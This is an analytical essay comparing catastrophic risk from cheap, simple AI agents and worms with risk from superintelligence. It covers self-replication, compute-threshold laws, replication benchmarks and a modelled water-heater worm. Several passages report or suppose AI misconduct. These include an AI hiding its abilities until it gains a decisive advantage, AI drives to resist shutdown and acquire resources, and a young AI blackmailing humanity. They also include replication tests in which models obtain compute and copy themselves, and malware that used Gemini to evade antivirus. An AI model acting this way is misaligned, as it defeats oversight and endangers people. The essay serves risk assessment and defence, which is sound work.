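Marklund and colleagues say that under these conditions random or simple behaviour is safe, and danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". Their theorem doesn't prove that simple behaviour is safe. The best uninformed policy is safe by assumption, because the threshold *T* is never above that policy's value *V*. Other uninformed policies are equally safe only if they are equally good, which Marklund and colleagues expect in many of the settings they have in mind but don't require.

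One example is an AI that writes software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will probably do little harm, because writing a change that people accept takes considerable skill. This argument is reasonable, but the safety comes from the people who check the changes. If the same random actions directly controlled the grid's switches, they could cause a blackout, just as a coin toss connected to nuclear weapons could start a war.

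A more basic difficulty is that a simple policy can still be an informed one. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long, but its author included information about a particular flaw in particular software. A random string of that length (3,008 bits) would match the worm exactly less than once in 10⁹⁰⁵ attempts, so random behaviour is very unlikely to produce it. The rules of any cheap heuristic agent also contain information about its surroundings, which an uninformed policy lacks.

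Such an agent doesn't meet the conditions for the dangerous case either. A worm with fixed code doesn't know the whole environment or choose the best of all policies, so it falls between the uninformed policy and the perfectly informed maximizer. Marklund and colleagues' result about agents in between, Goldilocks' Law, applies to a finite version of the model where some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. There, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will do better than *V*. A limited agent can therefore be useful, but the result doesn't show that every limited agent is safe.

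An agent that copies itself still fits the model, because the environment could turn the release of one copy into an outcome with millions of copies. But the model doesn't represent the copying, so it can't show when a simple program would spread. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) suggests what a more informative model would need. It examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction. To test the paper's version of the argument, a model must let an agent take apart almost any part of its surroundings and must include outcomes that represent extinction. The model must also have at least one of four further features, such as agents being able to copy themselves.

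Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They also distinguish it from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause a disaster. The quantitative version is the one that matters for heuristic agents, because even if extreme optimization is enough to cause extinction, much weaker optimization might be too.

Agents selected by their environment are a harder case. A population may start as random variants, but selection adds information about what works. If one variant in 1,000 survives a round, that round can add at most about ten bits, so 300 rounds could add about 3,000 bits, roughly the length of the Slammer worm's code. After enough rounds, the population's policy is no longer uninformed.

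Selection also resembles pursuing a proxy that carries no information about human preferences, since it favours whatever leaves the most copies. In the model, a fully capable agent with such a proxy causes a catastrophe. But natural selection is a poor maximizer, because it favours variants that work now and can't trade a loss today for a larger gain later. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how dangerous selected agents are. Marklund and colleagues also leave open when AI systems with fixed parameters are safe, since these systems don't explicitly optimize an objective after deployment.

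The model also fits poorly when the designer wants to do harm, because it defines value as value to the designer. If a designer wanted a massacre and the agent carried it out, this would count as success in the model. The theorem is about agents that fail to do what their designers want, so it doesn't cover some of the worst uses of heuristic agents, in which the agents would do what their designers want.

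### From catastrophe to extinction

A useful challenge for anyone who fears simple agents is to explain how an AI could wipe out humanity without being intelligent enough to improve itself. The challenge is based on the idea that improving an AI a little takes about the ability of a good AI researcher, while destroying humanity takes more. An AI that could cause extinction would therefore already be able to make itself smarter, and the danger would again come from superintelligence. Market crashes and aircraft software failures might come earlier, but they wouldn't kill everyone.

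This reasoning depends on the AI having to invent the means of extinction. It may not have to, because people can supply the means, as they have with nuclear weapons and might one day with mirror bacteria. An AI might also leave the difficult part to other software. For example, a fairly weak agent trying to kill people could use a specialized biology program to design one pathogen after another, without any plan for its own survival. Such an agent would be far less capable than a superintelligence, but its tools would have taken a great deal of computation to create, so this example is poor evidence about agents that require little computation.

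These replies only partly answer the challenge. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could kill enormous numbers of people, but it is hard to see how either would kill everyone. A process that doesn't pursue survivors tends to leave some. Humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history and settled in almost every climate, so they can survive without modern civilization. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, and if 99.99% died, about 800,000 would be left.

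*Consider the humble rock* takes the opposite view, that killing enough people for the rest to die soon afterwards "isn't that hard". For civilization to recover, people who could rebuild it would have to survive, find the necessary tools and materials, and pass on their knowledge for several generations. The essay puts the chance of this well above zero but low. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to later disasters, which is similar to Kasirzadeh's concern about a society weakened by earlier shocks.

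The survivors' risk of extinction depends less on how hard life is for each group than on whether the same thing threatens them all. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 4,000 separate groups of 200, and each group has only a 1% chance of lasting. If their chances are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about three in a billion billion. But if there is also a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a persistent pathogen or complete worldwide crop failure, the risk of extinction is at least 10%.

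The same arithmetic weakens the essay's argument about rebuilding. Only one group has to succeed, though any single group may be very unlikely to have the right people, tools and luck. If each of the 4,000 groups has one chance in 1,000 of starting a lasting recovery, the chance that at least one does is 98%, but it falls to 4% if each has one chance in 100,000. Shared obstacles could lower every group's chance. For example, earlier generations would already have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach.

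A failure to rebuild would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. The essay gives stronger reasons to think that recovery could take a very long time than to think that it would never happen. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people who lost it might well develop it again.

The argument that simple agents could cause extinction is weakest in its premise that enough harm can result without an overall plan. A capable planner could search for the last survivors, adapt to their hiding places and prepare for some to return. A simple agent could do none of this, so it would need conditions that kept it deadly almost everywhere for generations after it had destroyed most of its victims. Of the agents considered here, only mirror bacteria might stay deadly that widely and for that long, if they could survive outdoors at all.

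## How the threat differs from superintelligence

A superintelligence could discover people's plans to stop it and work around them, which a cheap heuristic agent usually can't do. Most of the differences in the table follow from this. The middle column assumes a superintelligence whose goals conflict with people's.

| | Superintelligence | Cheap heuristic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build it? | Nobody yet; at first, probably only organizations with great computing power | One programmer for a worm; a state for an automatic launch system or millions of drones |
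| How does it gain influence? | It plans, persuades and acquires resources | It copies itself, or people connect it to something powerful |
| Can it deceive? | Yes, by working out what observers will believe | Only with tricks already in its rules |
| Can people deter it or bargain with it? | In principle, but they may be unable to enforce a deal | No, only with the people behind it |
| How can people stop it? | By acting before it is powerful enough to resist | By removing copies faster than they appear, or by changing the environment |
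| How much warning does it give? | Weaker systems may reveal the danger, but a capable one might hide it | Often days or weeks while it spreads; none if it controls a launch |
| Is the damage reversible? | Perhaps not | Society could usually recover; mirror bacteria might be an exception |

### Threats, offers and tricks

A threat or an offer works only on something that can understand it and change its behaviour in response, as a superintelligence could. Stephen Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that criminal AI systems might agree to make obeying the law one of their goals to avoid "incarceration". Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a goal in itself and lets others verify this, because they might otherwise refuse to deal with it.

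Both ideas require people to be able to read an AI's goals reliably and punish it for breaking an agreement. People might well be unable to do either with a superintelligence, which could also make threats of its own. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which an AI only slightly more capable than people builds a doomsday weapon and blackmails humanity with it.

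Nobody can bargain with a worm, so deterrence has to target the people who might write or release one. It also has to work before the release, because once a program is published, other people can keep running it, as they did with Mirai.

The two threats also differ in how they involve deception. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to sceptics about superintelligence, argues that an AI with even slightly different values from people's would hide its real abilities until it had a decisive advantage. If so, good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of safety. A simple agent can mislead people too. Some malicious programs check whether they are running on an analyst's test machine and do nothing if they are. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a biological example, the new surface proteins that help viruses get past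 the body's defences.

But an analyst who finds such a check in a program's code can get around it, and the program can't invent another. Reading the code is therefore a good defence against a worm of a few hundred lines, but a much poorer one against a large neural network, because researchers can't yet read a plan from billions of parameters in the same way.

### Seeking power and persisting

Many writers expect a superintelligence to seek power because power would help it achieve its goals, whatever they are. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this. Bostrom developed a similar idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival and resources because these help with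 a wide range of final goals. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate decimals of pi could calculate more of them if it acquired more computers and avoided being switched off.

The thesis has limits, some of which Bostrom points out himself. An agent may not find resources worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to get them with little effort or has to compete with equally powerful agents. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as others with the same goals keep running. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making its achievement more probable.

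A cheap heuristic agent with no goals can look as if it wants to survive, because the agents that people find later are the ones that lasted. Suppose a million devices each carry a simple program that doesn't copy itself. Restarting a device removes its program, except for the 1% of programs that happen to start again with the device. If owners restart a random 10% of devices each day, about 1,800 of the 990,000 ordinary programs are left after 60 days, along with all 10,000 programs that can survive a restart. That second group now makes up about 85% of the remaining programs, up from 1%, although no program has changed.

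*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to support the view that natural selection can act on things that persist but don't reproduce. Copying strengthens this effect because surviving agents also spread to new devices. According to the abstract of a 2026 paper on AI that can evolve, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception "even in very simple systems".

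An agent that plans will behave differently from one shaped only by selection. Suppose a device's owner writes in an email on Monday that she will throw it away on Friday. A planner that read the email might copy itself elsewhere by Thursday. A program that only survives restarts would stay on the device and be thrown away with it, because nothing in its history prepared it for this. People therefore have to predict a simple agent from what earlier agents like it survived, and a planner from what would help it achieve its goals. Even then, Bostrom warns, they can predict a planner's general aims but not its specific actions, since it may find methods that nobody has thought of.

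The two threats also require different controls. Changing a planner's goals could remove its reason to seek power, although Omohundro's argument implies that it would resist the change. A simple agent has no goals to change, so people have to change which agents survive. In the example, daily restarts removed almost all the ordinary programs and none of the resistant ones. Using two unrelated methods at once works better. If one program in a million can survive each method, and the two abilities are independent, the chance that any of ten million programs survives both is about 1 in 100,000.

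### Who controls the copying

Selection doesn't always favour selfish behaviour. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates, which is all that natural selection requires. Systems that can preserve and copy themselves would then have an advantage. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals, because developers decide which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

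The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who wrote the 2026 paper on evolvable AI, make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the paper but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than the paper suggests. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even breeding can go wrong, because tests of a complex system's behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also point to recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they accept that this ability did not evolve.

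For cheap agents, Boudry has the better case for now. As he and Friederich point out, most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so selection has few differences to act on. Language models that pass on notes to their copies, as in Anthropic's tests, could change this.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the biologists mainly recommend that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That may be possible for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but anyone can copy an open-weight model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also object that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require such controls.

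### Where cheap agents fit among AI catastrophes

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes by how capable the AI is and whose actions cause them. They distinguish three levels of AI. Narrow AI is good only at particular tasks. Young AI is slightly more capable than people, can improve itself and has to fight for its survival. Mature AI has already taken over the world.

Cheap heuristic agents belong mainly at the narrow level, which includes drone swarms, accidents in critical infrastructure and computer viruses that use some AI. The danger of such a virus depends on how many machines it affects and how powerful they are, so one in nuclear control systems could be dangerous without spreading far. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a virus affecting only one kind of system would not cause extinction. They consider a global catastrophe possible if many viruses spread at once, or if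 a single virus designed to do as much damage as possible could adapt to almost every computer.

Cheap agents could also add to the risk at higher levels of AI. A young AI hiding from its creators would have little time and couldn't yet invent advanced weapons, so it would have to use fairly simple means, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a simple bioweapon or releasing a narrow-AI virus. If a mature AI broke down, the robots it had controlled might keep working unsupervised and evolve dangerous behaviour.

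Turchin and Denkenberger's classification leaves out how much computation an AI needs, which can be a lot even for a narrow AI. A program that only plays chess can occupy a supercomputer. The viruses they describe would build a model of the outside world and write convincing emails, which takes far more computation than anything Slammer did. Turchin and Denkenberger also count only human extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe, so their classification would exclude an agent that killed ten million people. They leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to later work. The classification can help identify where cheap heuristic agents could be involved, but it can't show how much they add to the risk.

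### When a planner uses cheap agents

A young AI that released a virus would combine the two threats, because a planner would have designed the agents that do the damage. This would suit the planner because it would need to design them only once. Bostrom describes the same advantage in space, where a superintelligence could gradually colonize much of the observable universe by building and launching one successful self-copying probe.

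A superintelligent planner that released cheap heuristic agents would be harder to stop than either threat alone. The planner could rewrite the agents' rules whenever defenders found a countermeasure. Switching it off would not remove the agents it had already released, but those with fixed code would stop adapting. Defenders would therefore do better to cut off the planner early, even if the agents were causing most of the immediate damage.

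A simple program can also rely on a more intelligent system or on people for what it can't do itself. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code to evade antivirus software. The company that runs the model can stop this by closing the account, unless the program switches to an open-weight model. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine ransomware that spends its ransom money on people who add new abilities to it, so the program itself could stay simple.

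### How quickly expensive abilities become cheap

An AI ability that needs a data centre today may later run on a home computer. Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. The research group Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. In November 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had estimated a factor of ten a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a factor of five to ten a year.

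A task that costs $1,000 today will cost $8 in three years if the price falls by a factor of five each year, $1 at a factor of ten, and less than a cent at a factor of 50. Estimates of the rate differ partly because researchers chose different tests and periods, and the fastest declines Epoch found came from recent data that may not be typical. Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduced the cost by a factor of only about three a year.

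Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones vary. In November 2024 Epoch put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months on a general index of capability. That average includes open-weight models far too large for a home computer. For models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, Epoch's August 2025 estimate was 6 to 12 months.

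The true lag in dangerous abilities could be longer than three months, because some developers tune their models to do well on public tests and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Based on these figures, if a developer's newest model had a dangerous ability, defenders would probably have between a few months and about two years before a model with the same ability was available for anyone to download. They could use that time only if the developer tested for the ability and told them.

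Falling prices alone won't turn a language model into a cheap heuristic agent in the strict sense. A quicker way to get one is to use the model once to write a set of fixed rules. Using the expensive model adds to the design cost, but the program it writes can run on almost any hardware.

### Comparing expected losses

Even if cheap agents are more likely to cause a catastrophe, a superintelligence could still be the greater danger, because the loss might be permanent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1-in-10 chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1-in-100 chance of human extinction. Let *D* be the number of people the recoverable catastrophe would kill. Extinction would kill all eight billion people alive and also prevent future lives. Let *F* be the value of those future lives, measured in present lives. The expected losses are

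*D*/10 and (8 billion + *F*)/100.

They are equal when *D* is 800 million plus a tenth of *F*.

If the recoverable catastrophe kills ten million people, its expected loss is one million lives, compared with at least 80 million for extinction. Extinction is then the worse risk even for someone who places no value on future generations. Valuing future generations affects the ranking only if the recoverable catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, and the table assumes that it kills one billion.

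| Value given to future lives (*F*) | Expected loss, recoverable catastrophe | Expected loss, extinction | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 80 million | Recoverable catastrophe |
| 2 billion | 100 million | 100 million | Equal |
| 100 billion | 100 million | 1.08 billion | Extinction |
| 10 million billion | 100 million | 100 trillion | Extinction |

A value of 100 billion would be reasonable for someone who counts future lives as much as present ones but expects other dangers to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. Humanity would then last another 1,000 years on average. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, that makes 100 billion lives. The last row uses a figure from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. With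 so many future lives, extinction is worse even if each counts for only slightly more than one five-millionth of a present life.

Some philosophers hold that failing to create people harms nobody, which would make *F* zero. Others count future lives but give less weight to later ones. Suppose each later year of life counts for less at a constant rate *r*, that the population would otherwise stay at eight billion, and that each victim of the recoverable catastrophe loses 40 years. In billions of discounted years of life, the expected losses are

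(1 − e^(−40*r*))/(10*r*) for the recoverable catastrophe and 8/(100*r*) for extinction.

They are equal when *r* is about 4% a year. At 1.5%, the rate the British Treasury uses for health effects, extinction is about 1.8 times as bad.

Money isn't always best spent on the risk with the larger expected loss. Suppose the same money could either halve the 10% risk of a recoverable catastrophe or reduce the 1% risk of extinction to 0.99%. The first option would save 50 million expected lives. The second would save 800,000 if future lives aren't counted, and would be the better choice only if *F* were above 492 billion.

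The comparison also depends on whether humanity would in fact recover from the catastrophe. If one in ten such catastrophes led to extinction, perhaps because the survivors couldn't cope with the next disaster, a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe would carry a 1-in-100 chance of extinction. Cheap agents would then be as likely as superintelligence to cause extinction, and would also bring a 9-in-100 chance of a disaster that humanity survived. The expected loss from them would therefore be greater, however much one valued future generations.

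## How to assess the danger of cheap agents

An assessment of a cheap agent has to cover its surroundings as well as its rules, because the same rules can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. The Slammer worm would infect very few machines today, although its code has not changed since 2003. The same program that opens a switch when a reading gets too high could control a kettle or a power line.

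The computer scientist Sara Hooker similarly argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that risk usually comes from the whole system containing an AI model, and from how that system interacts with its environment, rather than from the model alone. Stein applies this to AI agents, arguing that an agent's tendency to misbehave depends on its language model, but whether that tendency leads to harm depends on its tools. For example, AI agents have deleted companies' live databases because people had given them tools that could do so.

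In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure or politics. They are sceptical of much of the talk about AI escaping control, and they want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into society. This advice suits cheap agents, though it isn't aimed at them, because such agents get almost all their power from what people connect them to.

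### Thresholds for training compute

Governments mostly decide whether an AI model needs special scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train it. They measure this in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU can also classify a model by other indicators and benchmarks.

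American states set a higher threshold. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and in Illinois the duty to publish begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

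The main reasons for using training compute are that it is easy to measure and correlates with what a model can do. California's legislators also wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the same concern when he objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that this is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and could impose costs on smaller developers.

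Hooker calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Small models are also catching up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with eight billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Under the thresholds, two models trained with the same amount of computation also count as equally risky, even if only one of them had safety training.

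Developers can also improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute, such as by training a small model on the output of a large one or letting a model use tools. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more computation when a model is run could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of those above it. This has limits, because a weak model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

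Lowering the threshold for training compute would not solve the problem for cheap agents, because some dangerous programs involve no training. A model with nine billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold and a ninetieth of California's. Slammer was not trained at all, so only a threshold of zero would include it, and that threshold would also include every thermostat.

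The level of harm these laws require would not exclude a cheap agent. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. NotPetya caused about ten times that much damage. But SB 53's definition covers only incidents that involve a model above the threshold, and NotPetya contained no AI model.

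A person could also ask a very large model to write the rules of a cheap agent. SB 53 counts expert help as a catastrophic risk only when it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. A worm that a large model wrote and a person then released might meet neither condition.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as an imprecise way to select models for capability tests and reporting. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call them "one tool among many". They think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds would be better, since regulators can use both.

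This is a good reply to the complaint that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but it doesn't help with cheap agents, because the initial filter excludes them before the later tests apply. California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap when they wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. From 2027, a state agency will review the definitions every year, but its task is to keep them focused on the most advanced models.

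Compute thresholds can still give an indirect warning about some cheap agents. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If tests showed that one of those models could run a worm, defenders would have some time before a smaller model could do the same. The warning wouldn't apply to worms with fixed code, which people have been able to write since 1988.

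### Replication tests

Tests of what an agent can do are more informative than its training compute. Most existing tests are for large language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of replication tests designed by Black and colleagues. RepliBench has 20 evaluations, which test whether a model can obtain its own parameters, obtain computing power, copy itself onto another computer and stay there. In one task the model must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

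The institute reports results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and remaining on a machine.

These results don't show how often a model would succeed outside the tests, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt requires completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had to complete four steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The institute thinks current models are unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it has no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

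A test can also make a model look weaker than it would be in use. The institute found that software that helps a model use tools and divide up its work can improve its results. In late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. Guan and colleagues' worm benefited from similar software.

But even a perfectly accurate success rate would not show whether an agent could spread. Suppose a copy makes *a* attempts before someone removes it and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. While nearly all the vulnerable machines are still uninfected, its reproduction number is

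*ap*.

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time but gets only one attempt has a reproduction number of 0.6, so it dies out. Slammer succeeded about once in 57,000 attempts, but each copy made roughly 4,700 attempts a second, enough at first for nearly 300 new infections an hour. Yet Slammer couldn't do any RepliBench task that involves opening an account or buying computing power.

A test for cheap agents therefore has to measure how many attempts an agent gets as well as how often it succeeds. The number of attempts depends on the defenders, so a realistic test would include people who monitor the network and remove copies of the agent. Guan and colleagues' network had no active defences, so their results don't show how many attempts an agent would get on an actively defended network.

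### Risk pathways

Risk-pathway models take more account of the surroundings than capability tests do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies six types of risk, including cyber offence, along seven dimensions, then traces the steps from a hazard to an event and its consequences. The table compares Chin's classification of cyber offence with how the same dimensions might describe two kinds of cheap agent. The last two columns are inferences, since Chin doesn't classify cheap agents.

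| Dimension | Cyber offence (Chin) | Worm with fixed code | Trading programs in a flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: does someone mean to do harm? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Competency: does the harm come from success or failure? | Success | Success at copying | Each program works, but the market fails |
| Entity: do people or machines cause it? | Either | Both | Both |
| Polarity: does it come from one agent or several? | One | Many copies | Many programs |
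| Linearity: does it follow a simple chain of causes? | Yes | No, growth feeds on itself | No, the programs react to one another |
| Reach: does it affect people outside the activity? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Order: is the main harm direct? | Yes | Often not | Yes |

Although the worm is a form of cyberattack, it differs from Chin's description of cyber offence in the last four rows of the table. These differences matter because the methods Chin recommends depend on the answers. Traditional risk management may be enough for a simple chain of causes, but it can miss harm that arises when every part works as designed. For such cases, Chin suggests techniques that examine how the parts of a system control one another.

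For cyber offence, Chin treats a model with offensive abilities as the hazard, an attack as the event, and damage to infrastructure or supply chains as a possible consequence. For a cheap worm, it would make more sense to treat millions of devices with the same flaw as the hazard. Chin's framework allows this, since its hazard for environmental risk is energy-hungry data centres rather than any ability of an AI. People can then reduce the hazard before anyone writes the worm.

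The classifications involve a good deal of judgement. For the gradual loss of human control over AI, illustrated with the flash crash, Chin rates competency as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table. Chin also acknowledges that the pathways have no probabilities attached, so they can show where a catastrophe might start and where people could interrupt it, but not whether it is likely.

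### A procedure for cheap agents

No published method combines all the information that an assessment of cheap agents needs. The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence on worms, disease, markets and weapons:

1. Identify the environmental structure that the agent exploits. Find out how common it is and what change would make the rule fail.
2. Estimate the susceptible population, the reproduction number and the harm that each copy does. For an agent that doesn't copy itself, estimate how many people could build and how much power they might connect it to.
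3. Measure how fast defenders can alter the environment, including how long they take to notice the problem. Records of past incidents and surprise drills are better evidence than written plans.
4. Look for connections that would spread a failure. Find out what depends on the systems the agent can reach, and how many of them can fail before the rest do.

For AI agents, Stein's study provides a way to gather evidence for the last step. Public records of which tools people publish and download can show when agents gain access to payments or infrastructure, though they don't cover private tools. Stein has tried this method in a project with the UK's financial authorities.

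### An invented example

In this invented example, a country of 50 million people has five million internet-connected water heaters that run the same flawed software. Someone releases a worm whose code never changes. It spreads from heater to heater and can switch them on.

The worm relies on the shared flaw, so a software update would stop it. Each copy at first infects 0.5 other heaters a day (β). A copy lasts ten days on average, so the clean-up rate γ is 0.1 per day and the reproduction number, β/γ, is 5. By the growth equation for computer worms, the number of infected heaters would level off at *C* = 4 million.

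An assessment that multiplied the harm from one copy of an agent by the number of copies would miss the main danger, which comes from many copies acting at once. A single hijacked heater does almost no harm. But each one draws three kilowatts, so a million switching on together would add three gigawatts of demand and shut down this country's grid.

Defenders notice the worm when it has infected 1,000 heaters. The time they have before it reaches a million is

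*w* = ln((*C*/1,000 − 1)/(*C*/1,000,000 − 1))/(β − γ),

which comes to 18 days. Suppose they need ten days on average to distribute an update, with the same chance of finishing on any day. The chance that they are too late is then e^(−*w*/10), or about 17%.

For the first three days, a blackout kills one person in two million per day. After that, hospitals run out of fuel and the water supply fails, and the rate rises to one person in 5,000 per day. A one-day blackout therefore kills 25 people, and the expected number of deaths from the worm is about four. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others keep their central values.

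| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable heaters | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million | 0 to 4.3 |
| New infections per copy per day | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.015 to 11 |
| Average time to distribute an update | 3 days | 10 days | 60 days | 0.06 to 19 |
| Length of the blackout | 12 hours | 1 day | 30 days | 2 to 45,000 |

The length of the blackout matters far more than anything about the worm. That length depends on whether the shutdown damages equipment that is hard to replace, and on how well the operators have practised restarting the grid. Even a small chance of a long blackout adds more expected deaths than all the short ones. If 99% of such blackouts lasted a day and 1% lasted 30 days, the expected number of deaths would be about 450, and the long blackouts would account for 99% of them.

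Changing one input at a time can hide how the inputs interact. In a one-day blackout, the death rate after the third day makes no difference. In a 30-day blackout, increasing that rate from 20 to 2,000 per million per day raises expected deaths from about 4,500 to 450,000. An assessor should also vary inputs together, especially those that matter only in the worst cases.

Even the 30-day blackout would kill about 270,000 people at the central death rate, far fewer than ten million. At that rate, ten million people would die only if the whole world lost power for more than nine days. Anyone arguing that this worm could cause a catastrophe would have to explain how it could reach many separate grids and keep them all from restarting.

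### Patching and removing devices

Fixing flawed devices reduces the susceptible population, and removing infections raises the clean-up rate. In the example, if fewer than 1.25 million heaters were vulnerable, the worm would level off below a million infections, too few to black out the country. Evidence from Mirai suggests that internet providers can speed up clean-up, since owners cleared more infections when providers quarantined their home connections.

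Authorities can also clean devices themselves. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malicious software from hundreds of home and office routers, with a court's permission. Most were so old that their manufacturers no longer supplied updates. The FBI also protected the routers against reinfection, but only until their owners restarted them. A more lasting solution is to replace such devices or prevent their sale. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require manufacturers to supply security updates, normally for at least five years, but this won't help with the old devices people already own.

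Updates are also risky because they let one company change millions of machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Sending an update to a small group of machines first would catch many such errors, but it also gives a worm more time to spread among the machines still waiting for the update.

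If the dangerous part of an agent is an open-weight model, defenders have to patch the environment instead of the model. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can't repair weaknesses in copies they no longer host, and users can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

### Diversity of software

Using different software on different machines slows a worm and reduces the number of machines it can infect. Suppose the five million heaters each ran one of six unrelated programs, split equally. A worm that picked targets at random and exploited a flaw in only one program would succeed a sixth as often, so its reproduction number would fall from 5 to 0.83 and it would die out. If it could exploit two of the programs, its reproduction number would be 1.67. It would then spread, but level off at about 670,000 heaters, too few to shut down the grid.

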